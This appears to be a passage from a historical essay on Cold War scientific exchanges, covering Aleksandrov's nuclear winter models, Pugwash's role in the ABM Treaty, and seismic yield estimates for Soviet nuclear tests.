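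Dotsenko's case suggests that a chance to leave does not guarantee useful information. A defector may also be exaggerating or may have been sent to mislead, as KGB headquarters feared about Cook. Pasechnik's account was valuable because he had run part of the programme until he left and because other governments could check what he said. He was not travelling on an academic exchange, however, so his case is better evidence for letting scientists travel than for any particular programme of visits. Soviet officials understood the risk of defection, and those who decided who could go abroad had good reason to keep people like him at home.

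One official visit did change the mind of Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, who had helped to deceive the foreign experts in January 1991. That December he joined a Soviet delegation to American biological sites, expecting to find the secret American programme that had justified his own work. He found disused buildings and no sign of such a programme. He resigned soon after he got home, and in 1992 he moved to the United States and told American officials what he knew.

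## Vladimir Aleksandrov and the nuclear winter models

Vladimir Aleksandrov, a Soviet mathematician, learned to run a climate model on an American supercomputer in 1978. Five years later he used a model of American origin to warn that a nuclear war could freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere. American officials came to see him as a security risk and a propagandist, while several scientists who had hosted him considered him a friend. He disappeared in Madrid in 1985.

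The danger he publicised is known as nuclear winter. Nuclear explosions would set cities and forests on fire, and the smoke would absorb sunlight high in the air and leave the ground dark and cold. Paul Crutzen and John Birks raised the possibility in 1982. In *Nuclear winter*, Turco and colleagues (1983), including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that temperatures could stay below freezing for months. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons (equivalent to 5 billion tons of TNT) produced 225 million tons of smoke. The outcome depends on how much smoke the fires make, how high it rises and how fast rain removes it, and nobody had good measurements of these for burning cities. Robock (2010), in *Nuclear winter*, still thought that a war between the United States and Russia could have this effect, but pointed out that nobody can test the theory in the real world.

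### Computing time in Colorado

Aleksandrov worked on gases and plasmas until his superiors moved him to climatology in 1976. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) attributes the move to Soviet interest in fast American computers. The journalist Andrew Revkin, who talked to Aleksandrov's American colleagues, gives the fullest account of his travels in *The Curious Case of Vladimir Alexandrov* (1986). In 1977 Aleksandrov introduced himself to Larry Gates of Oregon State University at a conference in Tashkent, and Gates invited him to visit.

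Aleksandrov came to the United States in May 1978 under a US-Soviet agreement on environmental research. After two weeks in Oregon, he spent seven months at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, where he used more than 120 hours of supercomputer time. A simulation that took six minutes on NCAR's Cray-1A took 48 hours on the BESM-6, his usual machine in Moscow. NCAR scientists said they had supervised him throughout and that he had run only a simple model of the atmosphere. The Pentagon worried that 120 hours was enough for serious work on codes or bombs, but no evidence has emerged that he did any.

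Accounts of his later visits differ. According to the CIA, he returned in 1980 and 1982 for further study and again got access to a Cray. Revkin describes a six-month stay at Oregon State in 1980, when Aleksandrov sent his programs to NCAR and got the results back. Revkin also says that he never used a supercomputer again. At the end of that stay, the State Department stopped him from driving across the Southwest with his wife, though it let them fly around the country.

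Aleksandrov took home two versions of a general circulation model, a program that divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how heat, air and moisture move through it. The Soviet weather service had tried and failed to get one. The model he relied on was not secret, because Gates and others had published a description of it in 1971. But the visits gave him working programs and practice in adapting them to slower machines, which are closer to tacit knowledge than a published description is. The CIA thought this could benefit Soviet science and agriculture but did not identify a weapon that had gained from it.

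### The 1983 paper

In April 1983 Aleksandrov attended a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the American group presented its findings for review. By August he and his colleague Georgiy Stenchikov had their own simulation, which Aleksandrov presented at a conference in Erice, Sicily. The CIA thought such work would normally have taken years in the Soviet Union. It credited the speed to Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy who found the resources, and to the models Aleksandrov had brought back.

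Leon Goure, an analyst who wrote two studies of this research for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, reports in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (1986) that the simulation assumed a war of 10,000 megatons, twice the size of the main American case. The grid was coarse, with cells of 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude and only two layers of air, up to about 12 kilometres. However, the simulation was the first to model nuclear winter in three dimensions, and it let the ocean's temperature change. The American group had calculated only how temperature varied with altitude above an average point on the globe, so its model could not show winds spreading the smoke or the sea warming the coasts.

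The Soviet model predicted a fall of about 40°C over the United States, and temperatures far below freezing across the Northern Hemisphere for up to a year. Much of this cooling came from a mistake about optical depth, a measure of how opaque a cloud is. If a cloud has depth *d* and only absorbs light, a fraction *e*<sup>−*d*</sup> of the sunlight from directly overhead gets through. The American figures for optical depth included light that smoke and dust scatter, much of which still reaches the ground, but Aleksandrov and Stenchikov treated all of it as absorbed. Their depth of 7 let through about 0.1% of the light. In 1985, Stenchikov and an East German colleague corrected the depth to 2.2, which let through about 11% and made the predicted cooling less severe.

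### Whether it confirmed the American result

Sagan publicly thanked Aleksandrov, Velikhov and others for "organizing independent confirmation" of the likely catastrophe, and the Soviet press made the same claim. Goure (1985), in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*, objected that the Soviet team had borrowed its model, its war scenario and its figures for smoke. The Soviet team had acknowledged most of this in its paper. At Erice, Goure asked Velikhov why Soviet scientists did not supply their own data, and Velikhov answered, "we use your data, we just interpret it our way". Richard Turco, the lead author of the American study, called the Soviet work "crude and seriously flawed".

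Others judged the Soviet work more favourably. The CIA acknowledged in a footnote that a few Western scientists considered it original and independent. Decades later, Alan Robock, who knew Aleksandrov, told the historian Giulia Rispoli that simulations based on Aleksandrov's models could still reproduce actual climate patterns, according to il manifesto's *Vladimir Aleksandrov's inconvenient climate predictions*. *About the History and Modeling of Nuclear Winter*, by Tarko of the Russian Academy of Sciences, still describes the Soviet and American forecasts as independent.

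The two sides were partly addressing different questions. The Soviet simulation usefully tested whether the cooling would persist in a model with winds and an ocean, which the American study could not do. But it took its estimate of how much smoke a war would produce from the Americans, so it could not test that estimate, which was the greatest uncertainty. Robock's defence of the model does not address the smoke estimate.

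Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson at NCAR provided a better check on the Soviet result by running their own three-dimensional model. In *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (1984), they assumed an absorption depth of 3, much closer to Stenchikov's corrected figure than to the original one. They found that the interiors of continents could still fall well below freezing within days. The mistake therefore affected the severity of the cooling but not the basic Soviet finding. However, the NCAR researchers also had to assume an amount of smoke.

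Soviet scientists could have helped most by sharing measurements that Americans did not have. In the autumn of 1983 Sagan asked them for data on the particles from Soviet nuclear tests and the smoke from large fires, and asked which kinds of war they considered likely. Goure found that they never supplied any of this. Some Soviet scientists were interested in joint experiments, but the CIA believed that higher officials had vetoed them. So the exchange brought American models to Moscow, but Americans learned few new facts about nuclear winter from it.

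### What the Soviet government wanted

In December 1984 the CIA judged that Moscow's main interest in nuclear winter was political. The agency described a coordinated campaign to persuade Western scientists, and through them the public and politicians, that the American arsenal was already too large. The campaign also gave Soviet scientists a reason to keep visiting American laboratories. Aleksandrov spoke at a forum in the US Senate, testified to a congressional subcommittee and took part in a Vatican meeting on the subject.

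There is direct evidence for the political motive. Goure quotes a May 1983 speech in which Boris Ponomarev, a secretary of the Communist Party's Central Committee, told scientists to publicise the consequences of nuclear war and to discredit the idea that it could be limited. Aleksandrov's public statements suited this purpose. He said in April 1984 that a nuclear war of any size would mean "either the disappearance of the human race or its degradation" to a level below the prehistoric. The CIA reported that Soviet scientists admitted their errors in private but repeated the claims in public. Other Soviet writing on nuclear winter kept using the 1983 results even after Stenchikov's correction.

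This does not show that Aleksandrov was insincere. Michael MacCracken, an American climate scientist who knew him well, thought he strongly wanted peace and believed that publicity about nuclear winter might push both governments to disarm. The CIA noted that Western scientists overstated their conclusions too, and that two senior Soviet scientists, Mikhail Budyko and Kirill Kondratyev, had criticised the Soviet work. It also acknowledged not knowing what Soviet leaders privately believed.

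A scientist at NCAR told Revkin that American colleagues had pressed Aleksandrov hard in private to change his mind, and that his estimates were starting to come down. If so, personal contact was beginning to improve his science. But he did not moderate his public claims before he disappeared.

### The supercomputer restrictions

Aleksandrov last visited the United States in January 1985, on a visa to which the American embassy in Moscow had added a handwritten condition: "Not permitted direct or indirect access to supercomputers in the United States". The State Department told Revkin that it had never imposed this condition on a Soviet scientist before. Aleksandrov joked that he could get access anyway, which annoyed officials in Washington. In early April, an official told the American Geophysical Union that Aleksandrov would probably not get a visa for its summer conference.

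Two scientists also told Revkin that someone in Moscow had tried to log on to a Cray at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory by telephone that February. They had heard this from a government source, and nobody at the laboratory could confirm it.

In the summer the government tried to extend the restriction to everyone from the Soviet bloc. The National Science Foundation was spending $200 million on supercomputer centres at four universities, and its draft contracts excluded citizens of Warsaw Pact countries and China. Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses* reported that at least 17 supercomputers were already open to academic researchers in the United States, and none barred foreigners. Sanger's *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* (1985) reported that the Defense Department wanted to bar Soviet-bloc scholars from nearly all the country's supercomputers.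 Stephen Bryen, the official who had defended withdrawing papers from the San Diego conference, thought it made no sense to lend the Soviets a machine the United States refused to sell them.

Another Pentagon official, Donald Goldstein, objected to nuclear winter research specifically. Sanger reports in *Curb on Campus Computers* (1985) that Soviet scientists had asked American colleagues for supercomputer time to model nuclear winter, and that Goldstein thought such a study could also help them work out what a nuclear explosion would do to an American target. His concern had some basis, since the CIA had already noted that Soviet planners might learn from the research how smoke would hide targets from satellites and how dust would damage aircraft engines. But a global model with cells more than a thousand kilometres across would be of little use for studying a single target. Academics also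 doubted that Soviet scientists would reveal a secret military project by running it on an American computer.

The universities refused to police the machines, as Stanford had refused to police Umnov. The Foundation removed the clause, and the contracts of two of the centres instead referred to whatever national policy the government eventually adopted. Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers* describes the Foundation's alternative. The centres would give most of their time to peer-reviewed projects, record each person's use to the millisecond and give lists of users to the intelligence agencies. This would have made it hard to use large amounts of time unnoticed, but a user could still have disguised a small military calculation as something else. The Foundation also checked the names of 700 of its lead researchers and found only two whom the ban might exclude,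 both Czech. That count left out students and visitors such as Aleksandrov, the people the Pentagon was worried about.

### Madrid, March 1985

Aleksandrov flew to Madrid on 29 March 1985 to speak at a conference of nuclear-free towns in Córdoba. Soviet officials met him at the airport and took him to their embassy for about half an hour. Witnesses said he then drank heavily for most of the weekend, which surprised his American friends, and gave a short, dull speech. On 31 March, two drivers took him back to the embassy in Madrid on instructions from Córdoba's city hall, although he had asked for the airport.

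The evidence for what happened next is poor. Margarita Ruiz Schrader, a conference organiser, told Revkin that according to the drivers Aleksandrov had tried to get out of the moving car and had run from the embassy, and that officials had put him in a van. She later changed important details, saying he had walked away and come back without being forced. Staff at a nearby hotel said he checked in that evening, went out at about eleven and never returned. But the receptionist who described this had not been on duty, and the hotel had close ties to the embassy. The embassy informally asked the Spanish police for help the next day but made no formal request until July, after the *New York Times* had reported the disappearance.

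Everything else is speculation. A columnist for the *Washington Times*, citing anonymous intelligence sources, wrote that Aleksandrov had defected and was talking to the CIA. His friends doubted it because he was devoted to his seriously ill wife and their daughter. On 3 April, FBI agents asked one of these friends whether Aleksandrov might defect, which suggests that the FBI did not know where he was. Others suspected that Soviet agents had killed or abducted him, or that he had had an accident or a breakdown. Rispoli told *il manifesto* that there was no concrete evidence against the CIA or the KGB. In the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016), MacCracken still called the disappearance a cold case.

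### Effects on policy

The clearest effect of Aleksandrov's visits on American policy was the restriction on his own visa. His work probably also contributed to the wider campaign against Soviet access, since Goldstein mentioned nuclear winter. But officials said the main reason for new rules was the arrival of supercomputers on campuses. Nuclear winter had less effect on American weapons. In 1984 the CIA saw no apparent response to it in American strategic programmes, and thought this gave Soviet leaders another reason not to change their own.

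Velikhov said he had briefed the Soviet foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the general staff. The CIA believed that Soviet leaders had heard about nuclear winter, but it had seen no significant military interest and expected no change in Soviet weapons policy. Goure found no sign of an effect on weapons programmes or civil defence either. Both assessments predate Gorbachev's main arms control initiatives, so they don't rule out a later influence. Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that the Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a strong stimulus to act. The interview took place about fifteen years after the events, and he had other reasons to want fewer weapons, including their cost.

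Even if nuclear winter did influence him, he would probably have heard of it without Aleksandrov's months in Colorado. The American research appeared in open journals, and two other Soviet scientists, Georgi Golitsyn and Alexander Ginzburg, reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler model based on dust storms on Mars. Aleksandrov's visits gave the Soviet side a three-dimensional simulation within months and a spokesman whom American scientists already knew. Nobody had planned this when he came to study climate in 1978, before the idea of nuclear winter existed.

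## Pugwash, the academies and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which each promised not to defend its whole territory against nuclear missiles. Five years earlier the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had attacked the reasoning behind such an agreement as misanthropic. Several scholars give much of the credit for the Soviet change of position to American scientists, who had spent years making the case for limiting missile defenses to Soviet colleagues at private meetings. The treaty is the best-known case in which contacts between scientists may have spread a safety norm, and writers on current AI dialogues often look back to the nuclear talks of this period.

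### Why a defence could be dangerous

The two governments called limits on defence "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms" in the preamble of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972). Under the logic of deterrence, neither country will begin a nuclear war if the other could still destroy it in return, so each country's safety depends on the missiles it would have left after an attack. A missile defence threatens those remaining missiles most.

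Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack by either would destroy 800 of the other's, leaving 200 for retaliation. One country then builds interceptors that can stop 150 missiles. The interceptors would do little against a full attack, because 850 of the 1,000 missiles would get through. But they would cut the other country's retaliation from 200 missiles to 50.

The other country would probably respond by building more missiles. If one in five still survived a surprise attack, it would need 1,750 to get 200 past 150 interceptors, which is 750 more than before. Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. If both countries had them, the one that struck first would face only a weak reply, while the one that waited would face the full attack, so each would have a reason to strike first and would know that the other did too. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic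 Missile Treaty*, Rani calls these problems of arms race stability and crisis stability. If both countries limit their defences, each can feel safe with fewer missiles.

The argument works only for people who already accept deterrence. In the early 1960s the Soviet military still wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so a defence that weakened the American reply would have been an advantage. The argument also sounds perverse, because it asks a government to leave its own people exposed. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev (2023) recalls in *On Libya Antimissile defense* that Aleksandr Shchukin asked him, with some sarcasm, how one could forbid defence. Shchukin chaired the scientific council of the Military-Industrial Commission and was one of the main thinkers behind the Soviet defence system.

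### From Glassboro to the treaty

Kosygin discussed the argument against missile defences with British leaders in London in February 1967, before the Americans put it to him in person. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American official's notes from the British record. Kosygin said he fully understood that defences on one side could lead the other to build more offensive weapons. He still called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy", and asked what kind of philosophy "concerned itself with killing people in the cheapest possible way". He expected any money saved on defence to go into offensive weapons, and said he would rather get rid of nuclear weapons altogether.

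When Kosygin met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained over lunch why missile defences were destabilising. In the historian Hal Brands's account, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, Kosygin replied angrily that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral!" The official American summary, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, describes a less dramatic exchange, in which Kosygin objected to limiting defences alone but said he would agree with McNamara if the Americans would consider offensive and defensive weapons together. Johnson and McNamara answered that they had meant both. Kosygin then said that Vietnam and the Middle East should come first. He seems to have been more opposed to the American reasoning than to an agreement.

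The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, thought the setting had been a mistake because the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing in private. The American ambassador in Moscow reported this in a letter of August 1967, which the National Security Archive has published. According to the letter, Dobrynin also complained that a diplomat was at a disadvantage in this debate because opponents of an agreement raised technical arguments that he could not dispute. The American ambassador took these opponents to be the Soviet military.

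The two governments agreed in the summer of 1968 to negotiate on both kinds of weapons, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks until November 1969. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) reports that by then the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semyonov, said he worried that missile defences were destabilising. Soviet officials' stated position had changed in less than two and a half years.

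The 1972 treaty let each country defend two sites, its capital and one field of intercontinental missiles, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air or in space. The governments signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles at the same time, which partly met Kosygin's condition. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### Pugwash and the Doty group

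The Pugwash conferences take their name from the village in Nova Scotia where scientists first met in 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting. Pugwash is the classic example of a Track II dialogue, in which unofficial experts discuss security matters and may report to their governments but do not negotiate for them. When it began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to talk about nuclear policy.

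The large conferences were good for meeting people but less suited to working through a difficult argument. Participants at the 1960 Moscow conference proposed a smaller study group of Americans and Soviets. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, calls it the Doty group after Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who led the American side from 1962 until the project ended in 1975. The physicist Richard Garwin, a member, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that the group's meeting places included the Soviet Academy's headquarters in Moscow. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) quotes Doty in 1967 calling deterrence an "unpleasant code by which to live", but one that had worked.

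These meetings were short and repeated over many years, and nobody had to work in a rival's laboratory. The Americans wanted to pass on an argument rather than a skill, and Soviet specialists could also read that argument in American journals. Rani thinks the journals were less persuasive because they discussed missile defence in terms of American interests. In a meeting, Americans could explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union, answer objections and return to them at the next meeting. Soviet scientists could also judge whether the Americans meant it, which was important when a rival was advising them to leave their cities undefended.

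Von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* reports that in 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would fail against a determined enemy and set off an arms race, and proposed a treaty to limit such defences. In his account, two of the Soviet participants, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped to persuade their government. Both were well placed to do so, since Artsimovich headed the Soviet nuclear fusion programme and Millionshchikov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy.

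### How far the evidence reaches

The political scientist Emanuel Adler made an influential version of this case in 1992. He treated American arms control experts as an epistemic community, a network of specialists whose recognised expertise gives them authority on a policy question. In his account, they developed the theory in the United States, the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, and it then spread to the Soviet Union and into the treaty. Adler says American officials as well as scientists carried it, so even if he is right, Pugwash may have been only one of the routes.

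Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) concentrated on the Soviet side and gave the scientists a larger role. In Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues' *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019), he describes working in the archives of the Soviet Academy, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. He found one document particularly valuable, a September 1972 report in which Millionshchikov reviewed fifteen years of Pugwash. Millionshchikov wrote it four months after the treaty was signed to justify continued government support, so he had a strong reason to stress Pugwash's achievements.

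Evangelista is right only if American scientists put the argument to Soviet colleagues and convinced some of them, and those colleagues told Soviet leaders, who then acted on it. Nobody seriously doubts that the Americans made the argument. A March 1967 briefing for NATO's council, *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967), mentioned that Soviet officials and scholars had been hearing it for years at Pugwash and elsewhere. The briefers did not think it had worked yet. They observed that Soviet writers had understood the argument well enough to publish rebuttals.

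There is also good evidence that some Soviet scientists changed their minds, although much of it comes from Americans. Rani, who went through Evangelista's account step by step, finds the clearest case is the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation, presumably Millionshchikov. According to two American scientists who met him before and after further informal meetings, he was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Such recollections are hard to check because the meetings were private. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, identifies this problem for research on Pugwash in general.

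Much less is known about what the scientists told Soviet leaders. They had personal and institutional connections to the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to Kosygin and to members of the government's arms control commission, but very little evidence of direct appeals survives. Evangelista relies partly on signs that the government was paying attention. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defences and a Soviet military official argued against it, and political leaders learned of their disagreement. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Doty group that December. One Soviet participant in Pugwash was a KGB agent, who could have reported to the leadership directly.

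Timerbaev's memoir describes a more specific link. From early 1964 his superior at the Foreign Ministry, Kirill Novikov, had him collect reports of American overtures on missile defence from diplomats and from Soviet scholars who attended Pugwash. In late 1965 or early 1966, Timerbaev took the matter to the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who asked for a note proposing that the Politburo order a full review. Gromyko crossed out a three-month deadline in the note and signed it immediately. On 18 March 1966 Moscow told Dobrynin to sound out the Americans on limiting defensive and offensive weapons together.

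So reports from Pugwash entered Soviet policymaking more than a year before Glassboro, but they arrived alongside official approaches. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes Dobrynin's account of a lunch on 16 January 1964 at which William Foster, the director of the American arms control agency, suggested that both countries give up large missile defences. That same month, the head of the Soviet delegation was still rejecting the scientists' argument. According to Timerbaev, Novikov also knew that an effective defence was virtually impossible and that trying to build one would provoke more American missiles. Timerbaev does not explain in the memoir where Novikov learned this.

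Scientists may have been most useful in the debate that Dobrynin described, where Artsimovich and Millionshchikov could answer technical objections from the military that diplomats could not. This is plausible, but it is inferred from who they were, not from any record of what they said. There is also no direct evidence that leaders accepted limits on missile defences because they had come to believe the defences were dangerous.

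### Other reasons to sign

Soviet leaders may simply have concluded that missile defence did not work. The Soviet Union had intercepted a ballistic missile in 1961 and begun building a system around Moscow, but American missiles with several warheads each could easily overwhelm it. In London, Kosygin had already called such systems very costly. By August 1970 the CIA had noticed that the Soviets had significantly reduced their plans for the Moscow system, probably because they saw that an attacker could swamp it or exhaust its interceptors. If the leaders thought defence was futile, they could give it up with little loss, even if they did not believe it was destabilising.

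Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that leaders still had hopes for the technology and needed a strategic reason to give it up. The two explanations overlap, because American scientists had told their Soviet colleagues that defences were futile as well as provocative. But Soviet engineers could have learned from their own tests that defences were futile.

A second explanation is bargaining. In 1969 President Nixon proposed an American system called Safeguard, which survived in the Senate that August only because the vice-president broke a tie. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, saw it as a bargaining chip for limits on Soviet offensive missiles. A treaty would let Moscow stop a rival system, and Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms control agreement for its own sake. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful treaties have served several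 purposes at once, and uses this one as an example. If so, Soviet officials need not all have agreed to it for the same reason.

The Soviets did not bargain very hard over defence, though. In April 1970 the Americans proposed limiting each country's missile defences to its capital. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them get money for Safeguard from Congress. The Soviet delegation showed interest and confirmed in August that it would accept. Their acceptance fits a sincere wish for tight limits, but the proposal also let the Soviets keep the system they were already building.

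The official reasons for the treaty are a poor guide to what leaders believed. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would make Soviet retaliation more damaging. Congress then proved unwilling to pay for the system he wanted, and in June 1972 he told members of Congress that the treaty reduced the incentive to deploy offensive missiles. Soviet negotiators may also have adopted the language of stability because it suited the agreement they were making.

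Critics of Pugwash also doubted its influence because the Soviet government chose its own delegates, watched them and, especially in the early years, tried to use them for propaganda. Delegates who could only repeat the official line were unlikely to persuade anyone at home. But the government's control had weakened by the mid-1960s, and in 1967 the Soviet delegates argued with one another over missile defence, which a wholly controlled delegation would not have done. Because the government watched its delegates, officials in Moscow also received reports of what the Americans had said. The Americans were not entirely independent either, since some of them stayed in close touch with the White House. A US Senate subcommittee published a hostile study of the conferences in 1961, some Americans considered them a Communist front, and Soviet hawks accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism.

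Kubbig concludes that Pugwash and the Doty group made a major contribution to a radical change in Moscow's position. This is probably right about Soviet scientists, who had found the American approach quite alien. It is less convincing about Soviet leaders, who had other good reasons to sign the treaty and would have heard the argument from American officials anyway. The exchanges most likely made the treaty easier to reach by giving people inside the Soviet system arguments to use against the military. They may have been decisive, but only if Soviet leaders still had serious hopes for missile defence.

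The treaty's effect on safety is also easy to exaggerate. The Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing rapidly after 1972, much as Kosygin had predicted in London. Rani doubts it would have grown much faster without the treaty, since neither country was close to building a defence that could stop a full attack. The larger benefit was probably political. The treaty and the interim agreement were the first arms control agreements between the two countries alone, and they made later ones easier to negotiate.

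### The academies' committees and the Strategic Defense Initiative

Six years after the Doty group ended, the two academies of sciences set up something similar. Their specialists held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and the first regular one in January 1982. Each academy had its own Committee on International Security and Arms Control, or CISAC. The National Academy exempted these talks from the Sakharov moratorium because it considered them too important to stop. According to the National Research Council, the committees had met 30 times by 2004, always in private.

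In March 1983 President Reagan announced research on a defence against ballistic missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Yevgeny Velikhov, the vice-president of the Soviet Academy who had backed Aleksandrov's climate research, founded a Committee of Soviet Scientists to argue against the nuclear arms race. The committee wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, recalling that American physicists had persuaded senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences were futile and counterproductive. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, in Physics Today, recounts that the committee wanted to know whether the Americans had changed their minds.

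The letter is some of the best evidence that Soviet scientists had absorbed the argument, since they were now reminding Americans of it. It also suited the Soviet government, which wanted to stop Reagan's programme. Soviet officials' private decisions give less support to the idea that they feared defences as such. Around 1980, Velikhov took part in a Central Committee review of a proposal to put Soviet missile interceptors into orbit. The system was rejected as too expensive and too vulnerable, according to Garwin, who thinks the experience prepared Velikhov for the debate over how to respond to Reagan.

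Under Gorbachev, Soviet academics advised the government more openly. They joined official delegations at the disarmament talks in Geneva, spoke out against the Strategic Defense Initiative and proposed ways of reducing nuclear arms. The National Research Council notes that some of Gorbachev's scientific advisers were regular partners in the National Academy's exchanges. Ideas from the academies' talks could reach the leadership through them, but many of the same people met Americans through other channels, so it is hard to credit CISAC with any particular decision.

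By the end of 1986 Gorbachev was refusing deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan kept his missile-defence programme within the 1972 treaty. Sakharov, who had recently returned from Gorky, argued against this condition at a scientists' forum in Moscow in February 1987, with Western scientists present. He thought the American system would never have much military value, so the Soviet Union could reduce its missiles without waiting for Reagan to give it up. According to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, the Soviet leadership endorsed this view two weeks after the forum, which opened the way to deep cuts.

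Sakharov may have been supporting a decision that was already close, since two weeks is a short time for a government to change its mind. His argument also differed from the one American scientists had made at Pugwash in 1964, which was that missile defences were both useless and dangerous and should be limited by treaty. Sakharov thought a useless defence was not dangerous enough to hold up disarmament.

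## American seismologists at the Soviet test site, 1986 to 1988

In the summer of 1986, American seismologists set up instruments in Kazakhstan, within 300 kilometres of the main Soviet nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk. The scientists at Pugwash had mostly exchanged arguments, but the seismologists were taking measurements to help settle whether the Soviet Union had tested weapons larger than 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT).

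That was the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974. It applied to underground weapon tests, the only kind an earlier treaty still allowed. Both governments said they had observed the limit since 1976, when it was due to take effect, although the US Senate had not approved the treaty. Stations all over the world could detect an explosion of that size, and the dispute was over how accurately they could measure it.

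### Estimating a yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth by compressing rock, much as sound compresses air. Seismologists measure the largest swing in the first few seconds of the P wave, divide it by the time the wave takes to complete a cycle, take the logarithm and correct for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude, *m*. To turn this into a yield, *Y*, they use a formula based on explosions whose size they already know. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give its general form:

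*m* = *A* + *B* log *Y* + bias correction

*A* and *B* are constants, and the last term allows for differences in geology. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. According to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there.

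Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote a formula for each site, with *Y* in kilotons:

- Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*
- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so a legal 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk should have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get log *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81, or about 2.67, which means a yield of about 470 kilotons. Subtracting 0.4 from the magnitude first would lower the estimate to 150 kilotons, while subtracting 0.2 would lower it only to about 265.

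American scientists had seen this effect in their own tests. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

### The charge that Moscow was cheating

In 1976 the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well over the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a bias correction, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 and the right one for Semipalatinsk at about 0.45. Throughout the 1980s, the Reagan and Bush administrations relied on estimates that were too high when they accused the Soviet Union of "likely"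 violations.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adopted the correction to avoid confronting Moscow. The timing was convenient, but the Alaskan test had revealed the problem more than a decade earlier, and Evernden and a colleague had documented it in the early 1970s.

Surface waves offered a separate check, because they travel near the surface and largely miss the hot rock. Evernden and Marsh compared yield estimates from surface waves and P waves for 33 Soviet tests. Without a correction, the P-wave estimates were three to four times as large as the surface-wave estimates. With a correction of 0.45, the two agreed well for Semipalatinsk. The five largest recent tests there still averaged about 175 kilotons, and Evernden and Marsh expected seismological details to explain this.

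The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests above it. Such results are expected because both countries often tested close to the limit, and random error would put about half the measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion above it. The evidence was therefore consistent with Soviet compliance, though it could not show that every test was legal.

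Defense Department witnesses exaggerated how much the random error in yield estimates would help a government cheat. They told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and was just as likely to be measured above 600, so a government that cheated repeatedly could expect to be caught.

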